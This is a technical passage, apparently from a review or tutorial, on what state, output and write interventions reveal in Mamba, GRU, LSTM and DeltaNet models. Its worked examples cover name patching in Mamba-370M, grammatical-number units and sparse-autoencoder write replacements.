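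A positive result is easier to interpret, but its meaning depends on which quantity the experimenter replaced. In Mamba, replacing $C_t h_t$ changes only what the layer reads from memory. Replacing the layer's final output also changes what the current token contributed through the bypass term $Dx_t$ and the skip gate, so the effect may not involve memory.

### One name, two patches

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched both the state and the output of the same layer in Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers, numbered from 0. The model had to name the person who receives something. A typical prompt is "Then, Anna, Lucas and Maria went to the park. Maria and Anna gave a drink to", and the right answer is Lucas, the only friend not named in the second sentence. The model gets about 96% of such prompts right.

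The researchers corrupted each prompt by changing a name so that the answer changed too. Three of their five types of corruption replaced the answer with a new name, and the other two changed which names the second sentence repeated. They then patched values from the corrupted run into the clean run, one layer and one token at a time. They scored the results from 0 for clean behaviour to 1 for corrupted behaviour, and averaged the scores over 80 prompts for each type of corruption.

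Layer 39 stood out early on. When the researchers zeroed each layer's output at every token, the model could not do without layers 0 and 39, though the role of layer 0 is disputed. Zeroing the output everywhere shows that layer 39 sends out something important, but not when it does so. The patches at single tokens fill this in. Suppose the corrupted prompt has Peter in place of Lucas:

| Token at which layer 39 is patched | Is the name in layer 39's state? | Effect of patching the state | Effect of patching the output |
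|---|---|---|---|
| "Lucas" | not yet | little | little |
| "and" through "drink" | yes | large | little |
| the final "to" | yes | large | large |

The convolution in layer 39 delays the name by one token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's connections to the current token and to earlier ones separately, and found that the connection to the previous token mattered, at the position just after the name. They could also change the model's answer by substituting a name at the input to the recurrence, which is an edit to the write.

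The rest of the table follows from the order of the layer's calculations in Phylliida's *Mamba Lens*, the code library used for these patches. At each token, the code computes the new state, lets the experimenter replace it, reads from the result, and carries the replaced state to the next token. It computes the layer's final output after this loop finishes, and nothing from that output feeds back into the state.

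Patching the state at "and" therefore puts Peter into the memory. The two prompts have the same words from there on, so no later token in the clean run restores Lucas, and layer 39 reads out Peter at "to". Patching the output at "and" changes what the layer adds to the residual stream at that token but leaves Lucas in the state. The layers above make little use of the name at that point, so the answer hardly changes. At "to", where the model has to produce its answer, both patches change it.

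A researcher who used only output patches might well have concluded that layer 39 has no role before the last word. State patches alone would have shown that the layer holds the name from "and" onwards, but not when the network uses it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe layer 39 as moving information into only the last token position, which is right about the layer's output but would be wrong about its state.

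Patching one token at a time could have missed redundancy, for example if layer 39 had sent out the name at every token. To check for this, the researchers pruned the model to a set of connections that still gave about 85% accuracy, then cut all of layer 39's remaining outgoing connections except those at the last token. Accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so the earlier outputs contributed little even together. The researchers could not rule out, however, that a backup route took over after the cut.

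These results come from one small model, four sentence templates and single-token names. The difference between the two patches follows from Mamba's equations and should hold for any layer that stores information before sending it out. This study can't show how many layers work this way, or on which tasks.

### Factual recall in Mamba-2.8B

Sharma and colleagues patched outputs in a larger model, Mamba-2.8B, to find where it recalls facts. They used 400 facts from six kinds of relation, including capital cities, company headquarters and the sports that athletes play. As in the earlier example of Michael Jordan and Pelé, they copied values from the clean run into the corrupted one. They did this separately for the output of the recurrence, the output of the skip gate, and the output of the whole layer, which they call a block.

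| Restored value | Effect at the last token of the subject | Effect at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence output | weak | strong in later layers |
| Skip gate output | weak | weaker still |
| Block output | strong in early and middle layers | strong in later layers |

Restoring the recurrence's output at "Jordan" doesn't change the states of those layers, which still contain information about Pelé, so the first row doesn't show that the recurrence is unimportant at the subject. Although the memory's output there has little effect, the memory must be involved, because information about the subject has to get from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt.

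The results in the table also can't isolate a single layer, because each one comes from restoring a value in ten neighbouring layers at once. A single layer responsible for an effect would appear in about ten overlapping windows and produce a broad peak, but ten layers with small individual effects could produce a similar peak. Sharma and colleagues used the same windows for the components of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, because restoring one layer there showed almost no effect. Their results identify a region of the network, whereas Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's patches identify a single layer.

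At the subject, the block output had a larger effect than the recurrence and gate outputs combined. Sharma and colleagues subtracted the two smaller effects and attributed the remainder to $W_o$, the projection matrix at the end of the layer. I.e., they treated the block's effect as a sum of three contributions. But $W_o$ contains the same weights in both runs, so it can't itself carry a difference between Jordan and Pelé. The block output is

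$$o = W_o(s\odot g)$$

where $s$ is the recurrence output and $g$ is the gate output. Restoring $s$ and $g$ together restores $o$ exactly, so the remainder measures how much more they do together than separately. Suppose $s$ is 1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, while $g$ is 1 and 3. The product is then 1 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean one. Restoring $s$ alone raises it by 1 and restoring $g$ alone raises it by 2, but restoring both raises it by 5. The extra 2 comes from the multiplication.

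### Cutting one path

Sharma and colleagues then combined two patches. They restored the residual stream at one layer and one token, and held the recurrence outputs at that token to their corrupted values in every layer. If the restored residual stream helps the model only by changing those outputs, its benefit should disappear. They repeated the experiment with the gate outputs and with the block outputs. Holding the block outputs also cuts the other two paths, since both pass through the block.

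At the last token of the subject, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect up to about layer 46 and almost none after that. When the restoration came before layer 27 or 28, cutting the block, gate or recurrence path reduced the effect considerably. The block path mattered most and the recurrence least. At the last token of the prompt, the restoration's effect peaked after layer 46, and in layers 47 to 50 it depended heavily on the recurrence and block outputs. This is consistent with the model processing the subject where it appears and then, around these layers, reading the result at the end of the prompt.

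The experiment holds the recurrence's output fixed at "Jordan" but does not cut the recurrence itself, so the label on the first path can mislead. The restored residual stream still enters the write at that token, and later tokens can read that write from the state. If the experiment had also blocked this route and the convolution, nothing restored at "Jordan" could have reached the last token, and every score at the subject would have been zero. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs further outputs at the subject's own position. It does in the earlier layers, but after about layer 28 the residual stream seems to contain most of what later tokens require.

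The same paper tried to change facts permanently with rank-one model editing (ROME), which makes a small, targeted change to one weight matrix. On 2,000 test facts, editing $W_o$ worked best. This edit changes a layer's output but not its recurrence, at least until the changed output leads to different text. But edits to the matrices that feed the recurrence and the gate also worked across a range of early and middle layers. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the output at that place can change the answer, which is weaker than showing that the model had stored the fact there.

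### Evidence from newer models

Both 2024 papers report early results on the first generation of Mamba. Work from 2026 supports the distinction between storing information and sending it out, but it uses other methods and does not repeat the layer-39 comparison.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for the intermediate concepts a model needs to reach an answer. For example, to name the country north of the state with the Space Needle, a model first has to work out which state that is. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates an internal quantity into words by measuring how small changes to it affect the model's final layer, averaged over many texts. They built two versions of the lens for the recurrent state. One counts only effects that pass through the layer's current readout, and the other also counts effects that pass through its later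 states.

On Mamba-2, the second version recovered the intermediate concepts better than a lens on the residual stream in all six groups of tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.795 for order of operations and 0.706 for correcting typing errors, while the residual-stream lens scored 0.460 and 0.303. The best state lens also outperformed the residual-stream lens in five of six groups for Mamba-1 and in four or five for two versions of Mamba-3. In some prompts, an earlier concept remained readable from the state while its visibility in the residual stream changed, but there were counterexamples.

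In this situation, a null result from an output patch would be misleading. But a lens shows what a researcher can read from the state, and the model may not use all of it. Wang and Reid also edited the states, which does test whether the model uses that information, but they edited them at every token of the prompt and across the middle half of the layers, so the edits can't show when a model reads a concept out.

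Yarden and colleagues asked whether Mamba-2 fails to retrieve an item because it never stored it properly or because it can't read it out. For this test, they replaced the phone numbers in their lists with professions and trained simple classifiers to identify the right profession from the states at later entries. The classifiers did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, when an extra word had marked the right entry. The model itself was also more accurate on marked lists. The comparison suggests that storage is the main problem, which would have been hard to conclude from the readout alone.

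### Steering by scaling a layer

The place of an intervention matters just as much when the aim is to improve a model. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied activations in one layer by a constant while the model ran. They reported an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In Mamba-130M, they chose layer 20 of 24, where they had identified a bottleneck in the flow of information. They multiplied 435 of the layer's 768 activation dimensions by 5 and another 155 by 2.

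The paper's text identifies the steering target as the hidden state $h_t$, but a diagram marks the projection that computes the step size $\Delta$. Neither description fits the size of the array that the steering procedure changes. In Mamba-130M, that array has 768 numbers per token, the same as a layer's output. A layer's recurrent state has 24,576 numbers (16 for each of 1,536 channels), and there are 1,536 step sizes per token.

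Exponential growth is another reason to doubt that the procedure scales the stored state. Multiplying the state by 5 at every token and carrying it forward would make old content grow by a factor of 4.5 per token at a gate of 0.9. After ten tokens, it would be about 3.4 million times its original size. The intervention is therefore most likely a readout edit applied at every token.

If so, the gains show that the later layers do better on these tests when layer 20 contributes more strongly to the residual stream in most dimensions. They don't show that layer 20's state had lost information or that $\Delta$ was badly set. The paper calls the chosen dimensions "delta-sensitive", but it selects them because their activations vary widely across texts, which doesn't directly test how they respond to $\Delta$.

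The evidence for the gains is uneven. Conference slides by Mohan and colleagues give the average as an improvement in next-token prediction accuracy, which is not how these benchmarks are usually scored. In the paper's tuning data, a factor of 5 raised this accuracy from 47.0% to 48.5%, while a factor of 3 lowered it to 46.0%. Some long-context gains were larger, such as a rise from 84% to 92% on a test of finding one item in a long text. But in a comparison of layers on IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score was 72.5% both with layer 20 steered and with no steering. Steering the neighbouring layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. In this comparison, steering layer 20 did less harm than steering its neighbours but brought no gain.

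In another test, even deleting the activations of layer 20 raised accuracy, from 63.5% to 77.0%. Mohan and colleagues see this as a sign of a fragile bottleneck that concentrates too much information in a few places. But if amplifying and deleting a layer's output can both help, the improvement from amplifying it is weak evidence that the network had been underusing useful information in that output. Testing the claim about memory would require changing the state and $\Delta$ separately while holding the scale of the output fixed.

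## What does changing the stored state show?

Overwriting a layer's state replaces everything the layer has accumulated up to that token. In the linear layer of the earlier examples, with a forget gate of 0.9 and writes of 1, 0 and 0.5, the state at step 3 is

$$h_3 = 0.9^2\cdot 1 + 0.9\cdot 0 + 0.5 = 1.31$$

Writes of 0, 0 and 1.31 would have left the same state, and so would a single write of about 1.617 at step 1. The layer behaves identically from step 4 on in all three cases, because the state is all it carries forward. If an experimenter zeroes $h_3$ and the answer at step 20 goes wrong, the answer depended on this memory. But the result would have been the same for any of the three histories, so it can't show which token supplied the content or whether it arrived in one write or several.

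Repeating the edit token by token gives some information about timing. In layer 39 of Mamba-370M, this showed when the name entered the state, but not when the network used it.

LSTMs and GRUs add another ambiguity because their stored state also helps compute later gates and candidate values. A wrong answer after a state edit may mean that the network lost content it needed, or that it then kept and wrote the wrong information.

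### How much of the state to change

An experimenter can replace the whole state with one from another run, remove or replace the part of the state that lies along one direction, or silence a single unit. If $v$ is a direction of length one, removing it means computing

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

where $h\cdot v$ is the amount of $v$ in the state. These edits can have quite different effects on the same content. Take a state of two units, $h = (2, 1)$, in which the network stores one fact along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an unrelated fact along $w = (0.8, -0.6)$:

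| Edit | New state | Amount of $v$ | Amount of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| replace the state with (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| remove $v$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.0 |
| silence the first unit | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Removing the direction $v$ deletes one fact and leaves the other intact. Silencing the first unit leaves 40% of the first fact in place and reverses the sign of the second. So a unit can look unimportant because the rest of the state still holds the content, or important because silencing it damaged something else. Removing a direction avoids this only if the experimenter has found the right one. Replacing the whole state doesn't require knowing the direction, but it changes every fact at once.

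### Transplanting a memory

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, transplanted whole states between runs of an agent that learns its way around mazes, using a GRU as its memory. The agent moves on a 10 by 10 grid and sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it. After each episode it restarts the same maze but keeps its memory. It explores at first, and typically takes about 250 steps to find the goal and settle into a good route. It then repeats that route, and its hidden state follows a closed loop.

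At the start of an episode, the researchers gave the agent a state from this settled phase. The most common settling time fell from about 250 steps to about 50. The agent's weights were the same in both conditions, so the transplanted state must account for the difference.

To find out which part of the memory did this, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the states that vary most closely with features of the routes. They then replaced some of these components with random noise before the transplant:

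| State at the start | Most common settling time |
|---|---|
| blank | about 250 steps |
| settled state | about 50 steps |
| settled state, only the route-related directions kept | about 50 steps |
| settled state, route-related directions randomized | about 250 steps |

The partial transplant that keeps only the route-related directions shows that they are enough for the shortcut. Randomizing those directions instead shows that the rest of the state is not enough. Without this second result, we couldn't rule out a spare copy of the route in the rest of the state.

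None of the four conditions transplants a settled state from a different maze. Doing so would help separate knowledge of this maze from a more general signal to stop exploring, which a settled agent presumably also carries. The experiment also doesn't show how the agent built up its memory over the 250 steps, because storing the whole route on reaching the goal and assembling it gradually could produce the same state.

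### Patches that have to redirect the future

A more demanding test specifies in advance what the edited memory should make the network do. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this with a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. Their model has a recurrent state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide in a box. They wanted to edit the state once, so that the model would behave as though one disc had a different velocity, and then let it predict 12 steps. The model received no further observations during those steps, so only its state could carry the change.

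They built the edit in several steps:

1. They ran the model on matched pairs of histories that differed only in one disc's velocity at the latest observation, and subtracted one resulting state from the other.
2. From 1,024 such differences, they extracted the few directions that accounted for most of the variation.
3. They fitted a simple linear formula that takes the discs' current positions and velocities and the desired change in velocity, and predicts how far to move the state along each direction.
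4. On new cases, they added the predicted change to the state once and let the model run.

The third step means that the experimenter doesn't need to know the state the altered history would have produced. With one or two directions, the procedure failed the criteria Liu and Chen had set beforehand. Four was the smallest number they tried that passed.

They then repeated the procedure, unchanged, on three newly trained models. In the cases without a collision, the three models' predicted motion met all the criteria 86.7%, 100% and 71.1% of the time. In the cases with a collision, it did so 91.4%, 92.2% and 97.3% of the time. The 71.1% was too low to pass, so two of the three models passed in full. Random changes of the same size never passed. Edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong time also failed to produce the requested motion. The four directions were fitted only on changes to one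 component of a disc's velocity, but they also worked for most requests to change both.

Without these controls, Liu and Chen's attempt to edit a disc's position instead would have looked like a success. The edited models passed the basic test of predicting the new motion, but so did models with no edit and models with a random edit. The test was probably too lenient to detect the shifts, which were at most 0.20 units in a box where a disc's centre can range over 9.5 units.

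The velocity result shows that a small change to memory is enough to redirect this model, but not that the model stores velocity in four numbers. A follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), tracked the change after it entered the state. One step later, the recurrent weights had moved most of it into other directions, leaving only 0.8–13.7% of its squared size along the original four.

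The change had not dispersed, though. For each step, Chen and Liu computed how a small change in the state alters the next state, and used this to carry the original four directions forward. The resulting directions contained 86.9–97.4% of the change after one step and 87.8–98.3% after twelve. When they restarted the model with the change this calculation predicted, the model usually recovered most of the patch's benefit. They found the same pattern in an LSTM with six directions, although there they took the initial edit from the state that the altered history had actually produced.

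Each number in a Mamba layer's state decays in its own place, but the recurrent weights of a GRU, an LSTM or a simple RNN can move content from one set of units to another while the network continues to use it. In these networks, an experiment that edits a direction at one step and looks for the effect in the same direction later can therefore miss it. An experimenter who watched only Chen and Liu's original four directions would have concluded that the edit had almost vanished after one step.

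### The confusion direction

Liu and Chen judged their edits by the model's predictions. The evidence is harder to interpret when the measure comes from the researcher's own tools. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) studies a small version of DreamerV3, a world model with a GRU state of 256 numbers, trained on simulated control tasks such as swinging a pole upright on a cart. Aadithiyan asked whether the state records confusion, defined as the model having been wrong for some time.

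The surprise at each step is the gap between the model's prediction and its estimate after the observation. Aadithiyan trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell from the state whether the current surprise was above the median. On the cart-and-pole task, the probe's score followed a running count of recent surprises, in which each surprise loses 5% of its weight per step. This count explained 80% of the variation in the score, while the current surprise alone explained 52%. The state therefore seems to contain a record of recent errors, with a half-life of about 13 steps.

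Aadithiyan then removed the corresponding direction from the state. The probe's score fell by 0.586, whereas removing each of 50 random directions changed it by an average of 0.001 (standard deviation 0.026). Aadithiyan also replaced the state's component along the original direction with the component from another real state, to avoid an artificial value. The other state was similar in other respects but had the opposite level of confusion. With this replacement, the score fell by 0.761.

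The immediate drop is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. The probe calculates its score from this direction, so deleting it almost has to change the score. A random direction in a 256-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to it, with a typical overlap of about 1/16, so deleting one could hardly have changed the score much. The comparison with 50 random directions therefore mainly shows that the edit removed the intended direction.

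The later steps are more informative, because the GRU itself had to carry the change forward:

| Steps after the edit | Predicted from a 5% loss per step | Share of the initial effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 77% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |

Most of the mismatch arose in the first step, which removed 19% of the effect instead of 5%. From step 1 to step 10, the effect shrank to 62% of its step-1 size, close to the 63% that a 5% loss per step would give. The direction therefore behaves like a slowly fading memory, as expected from the running count.

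The persistence of the edit doesn't show that the model uses it. The edit also flipped 82% of decisions about whether to check a real observation, against about 25% for random directions, but those decisions come from a threshold on the probe's score. The edit had no more effect than random directions on two measures that don't depend on the probe: how far the model's imagined future drifted from what really happened, and how well the model reconstructed the next observation. Across five separately trained models, the edit affected the probe in all five, the decisions in three, and next-step prediction error in none.

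Aadithiyan describes the direction as causally load-bearing but concludes that it isn't the mechanism behind short-term prediction accuracy. The second claim has better support. The model keeps a record of its recent errors, and an outside program can use that record, but these experiments give little evidence that the model itself uses it.

Steering experiments avoid this circularity when they measure the text that a model produces. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, took the average difference between a model's activations on examples of a behaviour and on examples of its opposite, and added it while the model ran. They could steer recurrent language models through either the state or the residual stream. Using both had a somewhat stronger effect, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. Some overlap is expected, because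 a change to the residual stream also affects the states of the layers above. Successful steering through the state shows that content placed in memory can drive behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model normally keeps the causes of that behaviour there.

### Units that carry grammatical number

In an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, some important content depended on very few units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how the model chooses between "greet" and "greets" when another noun stands between the subject and the verb. They silenced each of the 1,300 units in turn and counted how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

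Two units, both in the second layer, stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10%:

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact | Unit 776 silenced | Unit 988 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
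| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

The model relies on unit 776 when the subject is plural and on unit 988 when it is singular. Silencing either unit barely lowered accuracy on simple sentences such as "the boys greet", because other units also carry grammatical number. These units follow the most recent noun, so they signal the wrong number when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. Silencing the ten with the clearest effect on verb forms together lowered accuracy on the simple sentences.

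Lakretz and colleagues write that they fixed a unit's "activation" to zero, but they don't specify whether this means the cell $c$ or the output $h$, or for how many words they fixed it. The wording suggests that they clamped it for the whole sentence, in which case the choice of variable makes no difference. A unit affects the rest of a standard LSTM only through $h$. If the cell is always zero, then $h = o\tanh(0) = 0$ as well, so clamping either one gives the same predictions.

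The accuracies also don't show whether a unit stores number or only passes it on, because a clamp removes both functions. Zeroing the unit once, between the subject and the verb, would separate them. Zeroing the cell at "near" would permanently delete a stored number, while zeroing $h$ there would leave the number in the cell for the verb.

The evidence that the two units store the subject's number comes from recordings of their activity. Their input gates open around the subject and close before the next noun, their forget gates stay open until the verb, and their cells hold a steady value in between. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and has unusually strong connections to these gates, which push the forget gates open and the input gates shut. Lakretz and colleagues also silenced a group of units that track sentence structure, including unit 1150, and the network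 got worse at agreement across an intervening noun. Such a unit can be important for agreement without storing the subject's number, because it controls the units that do.

The later study *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this was peculiar to one network, using 20 Italian language models that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers ranked each model's units by how much silencing each one alone harmed performance, then silenced the top one, the top two and so on up to ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance with two units silenced, and every model reached chance with fewer than four.

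Silencing more units pushed accuracy below chance, and the models chose the singular verb in most cases. A model with no information about number and no preference should score about 50%. These models defaulted to the singular, so the ablation removed the plural signal and left that default, perhaps helped by the singular noun just before the verb. Below-chance accuracy therefore reflects the model's default behaviour after the ablation as well as the information the ablation removed.

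What zero means also varies among the Italian models. In some of them, the main number unit is active for plural subjects and near zero for singular ones. Setting it to zero gives it roughly the value it would have had with a singular subject, so the ablation is close to a patch from a singular sentence. In seven of the models, the main unit is negative for one number and positive for the other. Zero is then halfway between the two values and may correspond to neither.

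In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) edited LSTM states to correct errors rather than cause them. They trained classifiers to read grammatical number from the network's states, then used the classifiers to nudge those states towards the correct number while the model processed difficult sentences. This made the model considerably more accurate on the verb. Silencing units shows that the network needs them, whereas this edit shows that some of its errors came from a corrupted memory of the subject, and that the network can use the correct number when it is stored. Because the classifiers draw on many units, the method works even if number isn't concentrated in one or two of them, but it can't show that two units would have been enough.

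### Where the effect is measured

The harm from silencing a unit depends on which words the researcher tests. Chien and colleagues examined the same English LSTM and identified two groups of second-layer units with mostly long memories. Nine *controller* units connect strongly to one another and to the gates of other units. Ten *integrator* units have some of the longest memories in the network but no distinctive connection pattern.

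The researchers silenced each group and measured the change in the probability of the correct next word, over 100 batches of 1,000 words each. They compared the result with silencing the same number of random units. The table gives Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread, where a negative value means more harm than from random units:

| Silenced group | All words | Last word of each sentence |
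|---|---|---|
| Controllers | −4.85 | 0.67 |
| Integrators | 2.50 | −0.34 |

Silencing the integrators did less harm than silencing random units when averaged over all words, but more harm at the ends of sentences, where there is more context to use. The controllers showed the opposite pattern. A researcher who looked only at the average might well have dismissed the integrators.

The effect at sentence ends is small, and Chien and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They found no integrators in a character-level LSTM or a GRU. Still, the reversal is a good reason to report the effects of a state edit by position, especially when the stored content is only occasionally useful.

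How long a unit retains context is also a poor guide to whether it carries a long dependency. By Chien and colleagues' measure, the two number units ranked only 129th of 635. The effect of context on them halved in about three words, compared with about seven for unit 1150. This is consistent with the number units' role, since they have to keep one piece of information only until the verb arrives.

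A unit may even matter because it ends a state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained simple RNNs to imitate a process that jumps at random between a few hidden conditions, each with its own typical outputs. The networks received only random noise as input. Their activity settled to a single point without the noise, but with it the activity lingered in one region and then moved quickly to another. The researchers confirmed by intervention that a small set of "kick neurons" started these moves. In a simple RNN, a neuron's value is both part of the state and an output to every other neuron, so holding a kick neuron's value fixed both changes what the network remembers and blocks the signal to move. If the jumps stop, the neuron was needed to trigger them, but it may not have stored which condition the network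 was in.

### States that the network never reaches

Many state edits create combinations of values that no input would produce. In a simple RNN with tanh, every unit lies between −1 and 1, so adding a steering vector that raises one to 1.5 puts the network in an impossible state. Less obvious cases are more common. For example, if two units always rise and fall together, silencing one of them creates a mismatch that never occurred in training. The network's response may then reflect the mismatch and provide very little evidence about how the network normally works.

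In a layer that is linear in its state, even a state that no input could produce decays in the usual way, because the propagation rule holds for changes of any size. Problems start when the layers above receive a readout unlike those they normally receive. In a GRU or LSTM, problems can start in the layer itself, because the edited values enter the next step's gates.

Small edits carry less risk, but a network's response to them can be a poor guide to its response to a full replacement. Chen and Liu used the model's response to very small changes to predict how their full patch would affect the next eight steps. The typical error ranged from 19% to 116% of the actual effect, depending on the trained model and on whether the edit affected a collision.

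Taking values from real runs helps keep the edited state close to those the network reaches. Li and colleagues' full transplant uses a state that the agent reached, and Liu and Chen built their edits from differences that the model produced. Aadithiyan's substitution combines the amount of confusion from one real state with the rest of the memory from another. The two states were similar, but their combination may never occur. This matters particularly for the confusion direction because it lies almost entirely outside the 50 directions in which the states vary most, even when the GRU's gate is forced to fixed values.

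Even a complete state taken from a real run can be inconsistent with the rest of the network. If researchers replace the state of one recurrent layer in a language model, the other layers still hold information from a different text. Replacing the states of all the layers at once restores consistency, but then researchers can't tell which layer mattered. This trade-off probably has no general solution. Researchers can at least compare the edit with random edits of the same size and check that the network still performs normally on unrelated tasks. If it does, general disruption is a less plausible explanation for the edit's effect.

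### Rebuilding what an edit removed

An edit can also fail to show an effect because the network repairs the damage. Suppose one unit, $a$, moves halfway towards a second unit, $b$, at every step:

$$a_{t+1} = 0.5\,a_t + 0.5\,b_t$$

Units $a$ and $b$ both start at 1, and $b$ stays there. If an experimenter zeroes $a$ at step 3, it moves halfway back to $b$ at each later step, reaching 0.5 at step 4, 0.75 at step 5 and 0.875 at step 6. A researcher who first checked the output at step 6 would find only an eighth of the original effect and might conclude that $a$ hardly mattered. Zeroing both units at step 3 would remove the content permanently, while clamping $a$ at zero would hold it there only while the clamp lasted.

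Li and colleagues observed a recovery of this kind in trained agents. After they disturbed an agent's hidden state or position, its activity briefly left the usual loop and then returned. They also started pairs of runs that differed by a tiny amount and measured the average rate at which the difference grew or shrank over 1,000 steps. The difference shrank in trained networks, both GRUs and Mamba, and grew in untrained ones. An edit to such a trained network could therefore have a large effect for a few steps that disappears before anyone measures it.

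The agent can recover without keeping a spare copy in its memory, because it can look at the maze again. The transplant experiment also shows this, since the agent still found its route after the researchers randomized the route-related directions, though it had to search for about 250 steps. If they had recorded only whether it eventually succeeded, they might have missed the effect of the lost memory.

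Cutting off new observations, as Liu and Chen did, rules out repair from the input but not from another part of the state or, in a language model, from another layer. Clamping blocks repair at the edited place, but it also prevents the network from storing anything new there, so the result no longer tests only what the network had accumulated by the time of the edit. Clamping is also more likely to push the network into states it would never otherwise reach. A useful alternative is to make a single edit and measure its effect at every later step. If the effect appears at once and then shrinks faster than expected from the gates alone, that is a sign that the network has overwritten or rebuilt what the edit changed.

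## What does changing a single write show?

A write edit changes what one token adds to the state and leaves the earlier memory in place, so it can distinguish between histories that lead to the same state, which a state edit can't. In the linear layer of the earlier examples, writes of 1, 0 and 0.5 produced a state of 1.31 at step 3. Deleting them one at a time lowers that state by 0.81, 0 and 0.5, which shows that most of the content came from the first token. If the layer had written 1.31 at step 3 and nothing before, only the last deletion would have changed the state.

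The result still depends on what happens after the write. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes how, in Gated DeltaNet, information from an earlier token has to pass through every memory update in between before it can affect a later readout. If deleting a write leaves the answer unchanged, the token may have added nothing useful, a later gate may have erased its contribution, or no later query may have read it.

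### Replacing a write with a learned pattern

Young's *WriteSAE* tests single writes in Gated DeltaNet. Each write, $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which gives a rank-1 matrix whose columns are all multiples of $v_t$. In the model Young studied most, each head's state holds 128 by 128 numbers, but two lists of 128 are enough to specify a write.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each example as a sum of a few of them. Most SAEs for language models learn patterns in the residual stream, but those patterns are vectors, so they have the wrong shape to replace a matrix. Young's patterns, called atoms, are rank-1 matrices $v_i w_i^\top$. Each dictionary has 2,048 atoms and uses 32 at a time. Young trained the dictionaries to reconstruct the whole state, which also contains older writes.

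The test starts at a position in a text where an atom is active. Young removes the model's write there and lets the model run on with one of three substitutes:

- the atom, scaled by its activation
- nothing
- a random rank-1 matrix of matched size

Young then uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the model's final probabilities for the next token with those of the unedited run. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

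In Qwen3.5-0.8B, with one head in each of three layers, the atom came closer to the original than deletion did at 4,481 of 4,851 positions, or 92.4%. Most other heads in layer 9 gave similar results, and so did Mamba-2:

| Head | Atom beats deletion | Median KL, atom | Median KL, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9, head 4 | 90.8% | 0.41 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9, head 5 (highest) | 93.2% | 0.75 | 1.56 |
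| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9, head 10 (lowest, 23 positions) | 82.6% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24, head 0 | 88.1% | 0.97 | 1.62 |

Random atoms did worst in Mamba-2, with a median of 2.32, so the replacement can't be working merely because it fills a gap.

Beating deletion is a modest standard, though. Let $W$ be the original write, $U$ the atom's direction with length one, and $a$ its scale. Treating the matrices as long lists of numbers, the squared error of the replacement is

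$$\|W - aU\|^2 = \|W\|^2 - 2a\,(W\cdot U) + a^2$$

Deletion has an error of $\|W\|^2$, so the atom is closer to the original write than deletion is whenever $0 < a < 2\,(W\cdot U)$. Even an atom only slightly aligned with the write can meet this condition if its scale $a$ is small enough.

The result for an atom called F87 depended on its scale. F87 beat deletion at 94% of its 300 positions when Young scaled it by its activation, but failed to when he scaled it to the full norm of the original write. (The norm is the matrix's overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) The cosine between F87 and the write, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, was typically 0.012. By the inequality, any scale above about 2.4% of the write's norm would take the state further from the original than deletion does.

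Even this doesn't explain all the successes. For 26 atoms the typical cosine was negative, so adding them at any positive scale should usually make the state worse than deletion would. Yet they beat deletion at 91.5% of their positions. Perhaps later queries read only a small part of the write, and these atoms happen to match that part. Whatever the reason, a good score in this test is not evidence that an atom resembles the write.

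### Where the replacement test fails

Young trained the atoms on states, so an atom can stand in for the latest write only if that write dominates the state. The gates in Qwen3.5 make this more likely because they fade older content. Young repeated the test on a DeltaNet model with no decay gate, where the state keeps accumulating. There, the atom beat deletion at 48.3% of 395 positions, no better than chance. Deleting the write gave a median KL of only 0.00023, so a single write in that model is a tiny part of what the head has stored.

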